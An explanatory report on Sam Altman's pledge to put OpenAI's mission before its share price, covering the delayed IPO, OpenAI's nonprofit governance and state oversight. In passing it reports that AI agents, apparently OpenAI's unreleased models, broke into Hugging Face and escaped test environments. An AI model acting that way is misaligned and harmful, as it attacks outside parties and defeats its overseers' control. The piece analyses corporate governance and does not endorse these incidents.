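# Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI will put its mission before its share price

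## What did Sam Altman say about OpenAI's share price?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In an interview published by Vanity Fair on 5 October 2026, he said that OpenAI will put its mission before its share price after it lists its shares, even if the price "falls a lot". OpenAI's shares did not trade on any stock exchange at the time, and Altman had already ruled out a listing in 2026.

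### OpenAI, its mission and its owners

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. *An Open Letter*, by critics of its later restructuring, describes the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of companies building powerful AI for profit. It quotes Altman writing in 2015 that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit".

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman accepted a similar definition in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but said that many people use very different ones and that the exact line matters less than the arrival of "extremely capable models". The mission is so broad that people can easily disagree about which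 decisions serve it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped safety language from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change and found it worrying.

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the present arrangement, which dates from 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also owns part of OpenAI Group, a stake that Fortune (2025) put at $130 billion, while Microsoft held 27% of the company. Anyone who buys "OpenAI shares" after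 a listing will be buying shares in OpenAI Group, because the Foundation is a nonprofit and issues no shares of its own.

OpenAI's for-profit arm used to cap what its investors could earn. When OpenAI announced its plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that the new structure has no such limit. Altman can now more easily tell investors that they can do very well, but they also have more to lose if he keeps his word and puts the mission before the share price.

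An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange, where their price changes throughout each trading day, and the company publishes its results every quarter. According to Fortune, Altman said in December 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have an IPO because it needs "lots of capital" and will at some point have more shareholders than American law allows a company to have without reporting publicly.

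A private company has no daily share price because its shares rarely change hands. It occasionally sells some to investors it has chosen, and the price in the latest sale, multiplied by the number of shares, gives its valuation. The figures in the news are often valuations the company hopes to reach in a future sale. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO at $1 trillion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) cites that report alongside Altman's reply that the company had no date in mind. By 30 September 2026, a Bloomberg programme was reporting that OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the listing on *Sam Altman*, a page of the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI. The official valuation doesn't change between sales. If OpenAI held back a profitable model this week, its investors might not learn what the decision had cost them until the next sale, perhaps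 months later, whereas shareholders in a listed company would see a new price within minutes.

### The Vanity Fair interview

Mark Guiducci, Vanity Fair's global editorial director, recorded the conversation with Altman in San Francisco on 11 September 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web on 9 October, gave a detailed account of it. Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI. Guiducci still pressed Altman, at least on this subject, asking whether going public would change the soul of the company and whether Altman does the job for power.

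The date of Altman's statement matters more than the content deal, because a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had just resigned and predicted a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all of humanity by 2030. Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*, described it as the week such fears reached the mainstream. Any head of an AI company had good reason to sound careful. But Altman was already talking this way before the scare. In August he told TIME that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", a remark ThePrint carried.

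His answer to the question about the company's soul began with the assertion that OpenAI "will not be like any other company". In that answer and the exchange around it he made seven claims, some much easier to check than others:

1. The mission and strong returns are compatible. Altman said he genuinely expects shareholders to do "super well". OpenAI makes the same forecast in its description of its structure, which has the mission and commercial success advancing together.
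2. If the two are ever in tension, the mission wins. This is the promise proper. Only a real conflict can test it, and somebody has to recognise the conflict as one. Managers who are confident that the mission and the returns go together may never see a conflict at all.
3. A nonprofit will still govern the company after it lists. This describes the structure OpenAI has now, and its legal documents at the time of an IPO will show whether it still holds.
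4. OpenAI will remind investors, and anyone thinking of buying its shares, that the mission comes first. This too is easy to check, because American law makes a company publish a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks, before it sells shares to the public.
5. The shares will probably be very volatile from quarter to quarter.
6. Patient investors will be happy over time. Dina reports no period, and without one a disappointed shareholder can always be told to wait longer.
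7. OpenAI is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Altman is accepting a specific cost here, although Dina's account has no figure for it.

Altman's most widely quoted line came when Guiducci asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and its stock price dropped as a result. "Then it falls," Altman said. "Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know."

A company can miss its profit targets because it held back a dangerous model, because a rival cut prices, or because its data centres cost more than planned. Altman's answer covers all these cases, and in most of them the share price would fall for reasons unrelated to the mission. His answer is therefore evidence that he would accept a low share price, but weaker evidence that he would cause one for the sake of the mission. His statement that the mission wins is more direct evidence of that.

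News coverage combined Altman's promise to put the mission first with his remark about share price volatility. Dina's opening sentence joins the promise to the words "falls a lot", and one version of the headline says the share price comes "second to its mission". That phrase is The Next Web's. Altman said "we are going to put the mission first", which means much the same thing. Zhao (赵), in *Altman深度访谈* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, linked the two more closely, reporting that the price might swing sharply because of a conflict between shareholders' interests and the mission. In Dina's account, the remark about volatility follows the question about profit targets.

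The appeal to patient investors also makes the promise less clear. Executives of listed companies often ask shareholders to accept some bad quarters for the sake of bigger profits later, and a shareholder can agree to that without caring about the mission. Putting the mission first would sometimes mean giving up money permanently, such as by never selling a product or by abandoning a line of research to competitors. Most of what Altman told Guiducci about the share price fits the usual request for patience at least as well as a commitment to give up profits for the mission.

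### What he told Fortune the same day

Altman went further in another interview the same Friday, with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) paraphrases him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause AI development or stop it altogether. If her paraphrase is accurate, it removes the ambiguity about patience, because investors could not expect to wait out a permanent stop.

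He also described what would trigger such a decision. According to Fortune, he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it will do what they intend. This is a more specific test than "tension" with the mission, although OpenAI would still judge its own safety case.

In his interview with Shontell, Altman also explained why OpenAI has kept a nonprofit on top of a business. "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time," he said, and "this moment that we're in now is kind of why". He said the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

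This is a real argument, and it offers something the Vanity Fair answers mostly lack, a way to keep the mission first after Altman leaves. A controlling nonprofit could hold his successors to that priority if its directors are willing to use their powers. The PBC form alone would not, because it obliges directors to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests, whereas Altman promised that the public purpose would come first.

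But he has not always defended the structure. Fortune (2024) reported that he told staff in 2024 that OpenAI had in effect outgrown it. At that time a nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled the business that took outside investors' money. OpenAI then spent months on a plan to turn itself into a for-profit business. Part of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, which Altman now presents as the reason OpenAI can resist its shareholders. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025. Altman's letter to employees, which Fortune (2025) quoted, said that the decision came after "hearing from civic leaders" and discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

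The idea of taking public shareholders and resisting them is also fairly new. In June 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with. He did not want Wall Street suing him over it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023). By September 2026 he expected to have public shareholders, and he proposed to deal with the same problem by warning them beforehand and keeping the nonprofit in charge. Such a decision and lawsuits over it are still possible, but OpenAI's need for capital had grown since 2023.

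### The second interview and the response

Guiducci interviewed Altman again on 2 October, three days before Vanity Fair published the remarks about the share price. In this second interview, Altman defended OpenAI's record of slowing down for safety. According to the summary on *Sam Altman*, he said, "I'm going to make many individual decisions you clearly won't like," and asked people to look at the company's trajectory over many years, which he called imperfect but "remarkably good relative to what I fear". This is a reasonable request from someone who runs a large company, but it makes the promise harder to test, because Altman can answer a critic who points to one decision that favoured revenue by saying that the trajectory is what counts.

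Dina's report includes no reply from an investor or a critic. The Fortune interview came out on Saturday 12 September, the same day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Before trading opened on the Monday, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were down 0.78%. Shontell's newsletter that morning linked the falling markets to investors weighing a slowdown in AI. One morning's futures prices are weak evidence of how investors reacted, particularly as the war in Iran was pushing up the price of oil. Unlike shareholders in listed companies, OpenAI's investors had no exchange on which to sell their shares as soon as AI executives began to talk about slowing down.

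## Why has OpenAI put off going public?

OpenAI took the first formal step towards an IPO in June 2026, and its bankers were working towards a listing as early as that autumn. Reports of a delay to 2027 also began in June, and they offered financial explanations. In September Altman ruled out 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason. If safety was the reason, the delay is an early case of OpenAI putting its mission ahead of its investors. Safety probably did play a part by September, but OpenAI also had good financial reasons to wait, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if safety and its financial interests conflicted.

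### How the date moved

Altman has never sounded keen on running a listed company. In December 2025 he said he was "0%" excited about being a public company's chief executive.

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was making the news public because it expected a leak. It had not chosen a date, and it might wait because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company".

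In a confidential filing, a company sends the regulator a draft of its prospectus and gets comments before the public can read it. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* took OpenAI's filing as a sign that the company wanted to be ready to list at any time. Filing doesn't oblige a company to go public. OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the prospectus warns buyers that the mission comes first, as Altman said it would.

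Lipschultz (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as soon as the fall. Two days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026) reported that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year". On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," if not sooner. Altman ruled out 2026 in his Fortune interview on 11 September. Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation.

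The delay is shorter than some headlines suggest. Altman told his staff "within the next year" in June 2026, so a listing in the first half of 2027 would still match his statement. It would miss the autumn date that unnamed people gave Lipschultz. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had at first expected to list in 2026.

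### The explanations

The earliest explanation was price. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote on 29 June that Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, only about 17% above the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, wrote that Altman had also reportedly turned down an earlier debut at a lower price. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell on the news. These accounts of Altman's decisions are second-hand, and he gave a different reason for the delay when he spoke on the record.

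The New York Times report gave the state of the stock market as a reason. According to Ma, a top consideration was the $85 billion IPO of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX's shares jumped at first, taking its valuation to $1.8 trillion, and then quickly tumbled. The war in Iran was also unsettling markets. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because a weak market would make $1 trillion difficult to get.

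Friar's remarks in August were about whether the business was ready. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that an earlier listing depended on growth holding up. OpenAI soon had another reason to wait. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue, which extends a recent period's sales to a full year, was $50 billion. That was nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). A listed company could expect its share price to crash and its shareholders to sue after such a correction, while a private company can get through it with some difficult conversations.

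Safety is the only explanation Altman gave on the record. He told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate, and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company". AI agents had broken into outside websites that summer, so he had real events to point to. But he also said that OpenAI would list when the business was ready, so his own account was not purely about safety.

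### Was safety the real reason?

Stan counted three explanations for the same 2027 date (valuation, readiness and safety) and added that this "does not make the safety explanation untrue". That's fair, since a company can start with one reason for a decision and find a better one later.

Stan places Friar's remark before the June reports, but PYMNTS dates it to 19 August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. So a month after the most alarming incident of the summer, OpenAI's finance chief was still leaving open a listing in 2026, and Dina reported that the condition was growth. By the time Altman ruled one out three weeks later, public alarm about AI had risen sharply. OpenAI also gave investors the lower revenue figure in September. Either the public alarm or the lower revenue figure could have been the deciding reason for the delay.

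Altman's case is stronger than the timing alone suggests. He had worried since at least 2023 that public shareholders would object to a strange but necessary decision, so he did not invent the concern in September to cover for a weak market. He was also considering such a decision that week, when, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ma, Altman had told employees that OpenAI might slow down its most advanced AI. A company that may slow its own product has good reason to do so before it sells shares, because investors counting on growth could fairly complain if it waited until afterwards.

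However, Altman named no piece of safety work that OpenAI had to finish before listing, so nobody can tell when the safety reason for waiting no longer applies. Delaying an IPO doesn't by itself make any model safer, and OpenAI went on releasing models while it waited, including GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, in early November. Staying private also delays the prospectus in which OpenAI must describe its risks to the public. Anthropic went public in November despite the same fears, so those fears did not make an IPO impossible, although Altman could reply that Anthropic should have waited too.

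The safety and financial reasons also overlap. A safety scare makes investors worry about regulation, lawsuits and a possible pause, so they offer less for the shares. "An ill-advised moment" could therefore mean that listing would be irresponsible, that OpenAI would get a poor price, or both. Estrada wrote that safety concerns were "contributing to" the delay, which is a more modest claim than Altman's and fits the evidence better. Friar and Altman may also have wanted the delay for different reasons, Friar because of the accounts and Altman because of control of the models.

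### What private money makes possible

Companies usually go public at least partly to raise money, but OpenAI had already raised $122 billion privately in March, at an $852 billion valuation. That is far more than the $85 billion SpaceX raised from the public. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others took part in OpenAI's round, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By waiting, OpenAI mainly gave up an easy way for employees and early investors to sell their shares, and listed shares it could use to buy other companies.

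OpenAI also had plenty of money left. A source familiar with its finances said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, $130 billion would last almost three years if OpenAI can spend all of it, though its spending is likely to grow. Altman's remark to Fortune that "we don't feel pressure" to list was therefore believable in September, but it also shows how little he gave up by delaying.

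OpenAI found it harder to raise more. Some accounts of the September talks put the new valuation at about $1.2 trillion, but the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the amount to about $20 billion by 31 October, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. On 6 November investors sent the first $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

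The funding round was still open in early December. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report on 12 November that the total had reached $15 billion, but the Financial Times put it at about $11 billion on 1 December. According to Faisal's summary of the more detailed Financial Times report, OpenAI was giving investors extra time to commit. One financial adviser said that not a single wealthy client was interested and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". OpenAI responded by citing its growth, including 1.2 billion weekly users.

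The round was disappointing only by OpenAI's standards. It valued the company 47% higher than in March and well above the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly wanted in June, so on paper he got the valuation he wanted without taking the company public.

Public investors might not accept the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI's latest investors paid. Those investors bought less than 1% of the company for $11 billion, so a small group was enough to set the valuation, whereas an IPO would need many more buyers. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a lower valuation unless the mood improved. The latest investors would then start with a loss, and that risk gives OpenAI a new financial reason to wait.

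Staying private also doesn't free Altman from investors. They refused to pay $1.4 trillion, and Landymore describes them as frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances. If private money ran short, OpenAI might have to list to raise cash, and that is when it would be riskiest to tell public investors that the share price might "fall a lot".

### The latest word on timing

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December, the Financial Times narrowed this to the first half of the year. Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic listed, so Anthropic's IPO can't have caused the delay, although *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) presents it as the cause. Anthropic's debut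 may still have made it harder for OpenAI to defend its valuation.

On 4 December Forlini said only that OpenAI planned to go public "sometime in 2027". She also noted that Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price, which could help OpenAI if it times its own offering well. Demand that strong would be a much better test of Altman's explanation than September was, because delaying the listing to finish safety work would then cost OpenAI money.

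## Who decides what the mission requires, and can they overrule investors?

On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors can overrule investors, and the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. On most other matters, such as prices, lobbying and the pace of growth, they may put the mission first but don't have to. Altman made no such distinction when he said the mission wins. Where the directors have discretion, his promise depends on what he and they choose to do.

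### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began with no investors to overrule. According to registration papers from OpenAI (2017), its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation as ruling out "the private gain of any person".

OpenAI's for-profit arm, created in 2019, brought in investors but left the nonprofit in charge of its management. Investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, according to the economist Luigi Zingales, cited in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

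In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to an ordinary for-profit structure, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. That December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

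Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to agree in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

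Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI was still defending the rest of the plan. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of spreading "serious misconceptions" about it. *Obsolete* reports that OpenAI also told Bonta's office that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role in governing the company. OpenAI had an interest in making the old structure look unworkable, but if its account is accurate, investors believed the nonprofit could cost them money.

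The October 2025 recapitalization replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. California and Delaware allowed it on conditions that critics count as 20 concessions. The table condenses a comparison in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that had opposed the plan and includes a former OpenAI employee.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
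|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| What can attorneys general oversee? | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the state agreements |

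The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI may matter most for Altman's promise. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it. Now OpenAI Group can sell AGI like any other product unless the Foundation stops it on safety grounds or replaces the directors.

### Class N stock and the choice of directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, and its control depends little on how many ordinary shares it owns. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds Class N stock. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary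 shares and still choose the board. Fortune confused ownership with control when it wrote in February 2026 that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" by keeping a 26% stake.

Class N stock also gives the Foundation a veto over changes that might let investors in by another route. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the article of the certificate that sets out the mission;
- change the company's governance guidelines;
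- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create new shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B shares in acquisitions and similar deals;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

An investor who bought most of the ordinary shares therefore still couldn't install a new board.

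Investors can remove directors, though. Some early accounts, including Obsolete's, said only the Foundation could remove them, but Not For Private Gain found in the certificate that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can too. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the threshold means two-thirds of all shares, with one vote each, and the Foundation votes its original 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. The Foundation would then appoint the replacement. Investors could use this power to punish a director who had cost them money, and that prospect might make some directors more cautious about decisions that would hurt investors, but investors couldn't use it to take over the company.

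A bigger weakness is that the Foundation can give up its Class N stock. The California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, so the structure protects the mission from investors only while the directors want it to. The Foundation must warn California before it consents to a "change of control", which would probably cover giving up the stock, although the agreement doesn't name that step.

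### The balancing duty and the mission-only rule

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and reach one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

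This leaves directors free to accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, or to decide that they have given the mission enough attention this year. When OpenAI first proposed keeping the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation, Not For Private Gain warned in a May 2025 letter that the corporation's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation created one.

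The mission-only rule creates such a duty for part of the directors' work. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The rule is in the company's certificate and relies on section 141(a) of the same Delaware law, which allows a certificate to depart from the usual arrangements for running a company.

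Suppose holding back a model would cost OpenAI $10 billion. Under the balancing duty, directors would have to weigh the shareholders' loss, and might reasonably conclude that a small reduction in risk wasn't worth it. Under the mission-only rule, they would have to ignore the shareholders' loss.

A director could still raise money as a means to the mission, arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals and that humanity would be worse off if those rivals built AGI first. The rule doesn't plainly exclude that argument if the director is sincere, so a board that considers only the mission won't necessarily choose the cautious option. But under the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it. The states made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter, but Not For Private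 Gain notes that this commitment isn't in the certificate and so doesn't legally bind the company.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and Bracy says the certificate doesn't define the term. The California agreement's definition includes every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee. An issue therefore comes under the rule once the committee properly takes it up, but OpenAI hasn't published the documents that set out the committee's remit.

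Pricing and the pace of growth are not clearly safety matters, so the balancing duty applies to them. Lobbying is a more troubling gap. Opposing a law that required safety tests of every AI company could affect safety more than releasing one more model. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover such decisions. Advertising could be either a business or a safety matter. The price of an ad is a business matter, but a design that keeps anxious teenagers talking to ChatGPT for hours might be a safety matter, and the California agreement commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers.

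The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission on all subjects, including ordinary business decisions. They could replace OpenAI Group directors who always favoured shareholders when weighing them against the mission, but they would have to decide that a series of ordinary business decisions justified doing so. On safety, by contrast, the mission comes first in each individual decision.

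### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee that can stop a release belongs to the Foundation's board, so no shareholder elects its members. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds are company policy, so OpenAI can rewrite them, but doing so wouldn't change the committee's power.

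The California agreement requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

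Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but noted that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but weaker evidence that it would cancel a lucrative one, because a short delay may cost OpenAI very little and the lack of pushback may mean that the stakes were low.

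The committee also has to know what is happening inside OpenAI. Models that OpenAI hadn't released carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented it. The committee also oversees development, which should include testing. Yet Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

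Its members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's products.

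The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page marking one year of the state agreements, says the Foundation must properly staff the committee. The California agreement is less specific. It requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation's directors already have the power to get the committee more staff if it is short of them.

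### What the attorneys general can do

The state agreements give a role to two officials who own no shares and sit on neither board. California's attorney general can meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. The meetings let the state ask questions but give it no power to approve decisions, and their content is not public.

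The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is incomplete until it contains all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to study it. The notice requirement doesn't include a veto, but it gives the state three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

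Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel it on its own after listing its shares.

The attorneys general can also enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could, in principle, intervene if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission. Shareholders might object if OpenAI gave up profits for safety, whereas the attorneys general would have more reason to object if it didn't.

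But the safeguard depends on who the attorneys general are. Both are elected, and OpenAI is a powerful employer in California. Obsolete argued that approving the restructuring was ultimately a political decision, and cited reports that OpenAI executives had talked of leaving the state if they didn't get their way. Altman, however, wrote that he had told Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave.

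Bonta's office defended the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Events in 2026 partly support them. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California had opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then issued a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In November, Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

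The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which the state can also use against companies that have no mission. The suit is strong evidence that an attorney general will confront OpenAI, but the court may never have to decide how to enforce the mission-only rule.

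### A profitable model that fails a safety review

Imagine that OpenAI has a model worth billions of dollars a year, and a safety review finds that users can easily get around its safeguards. The decision would run roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's staff judge the model under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on when a model is safe to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Management can hold the model back at this stage without asking investors.
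2. If management wants to release the model anyway, the Safety and Security Committee can demand better safeguards or halt the release. Its only standard is the mission.
3. OpenAI Group's board can't answer that the halt is too expensive for shareholders, because the mission-only rule binds it too. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could enforce its contract and replace the directors.
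4. Shareholders could protest, sell, or try to gather a two-thirds vote against some of the directors. They could also sue, but they would have trouble arguing that directors gave too little weight to profit when the certificate told them to give it none.
5. If the committee allowed the release, the attorneys general could ask whether its members had considered only the mission.

In this case Altman's promise has legal force, because the people who decide can act against investors' interests and are instructed to disregard investors' losses. Cases are harder when no one has yet said that the model failed. Reviews often leave room for judgment, and managers who want a release can honestly read a borderline result as a pass. The committee's part-time members would then have to question that reading, relying mostly on the company's own evidence.

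OpenAI is also changing its policies. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this framework weaker, partly because it applies largely to models released outside the company. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect, and after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised in August to update it. The committee could still impose stricter conditions under either document.

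### A decision to grow more slowly

Now suppose OpenAI considers showing fewer advertisements in ChatGPT. Nobody thinks the advertisements are dangerous, but Altman believes people will get more from the product with fewer of them. The change would reduce revenue growth for several years.

Management would make the proposal, and OpenAI Group's board could approve or reject it under the balancing duty. The directors could lawfully accept slower growth, because users' interests and the public benefit both count. They could also decide that shareholders had waited long enough. The Safety and Security Committee would have no obvious role.

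The Foundation could object to a choice that favoured revenue, but most of its directors sit on both boards, so they would be objecting to their own decision. An attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed the mission by tolerating an ordinary advertising policy. That would be difficult, because people can reasonably believe that many advertising policies are compatible with benefiting humanity, since advertising might pay for free access to ChatGPT. If the board instead put the mission first, shareholders who disliked the slower growth could organise a vote against directors or sue over the balance the board had struck.

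The law therefore allows OpenAI to grow its revenue more slowly, as Altman told Vanity Fair it was ready to do, but nobody can readily make him do it. A later chief executive could abandon the policy without breaking either state agreement.

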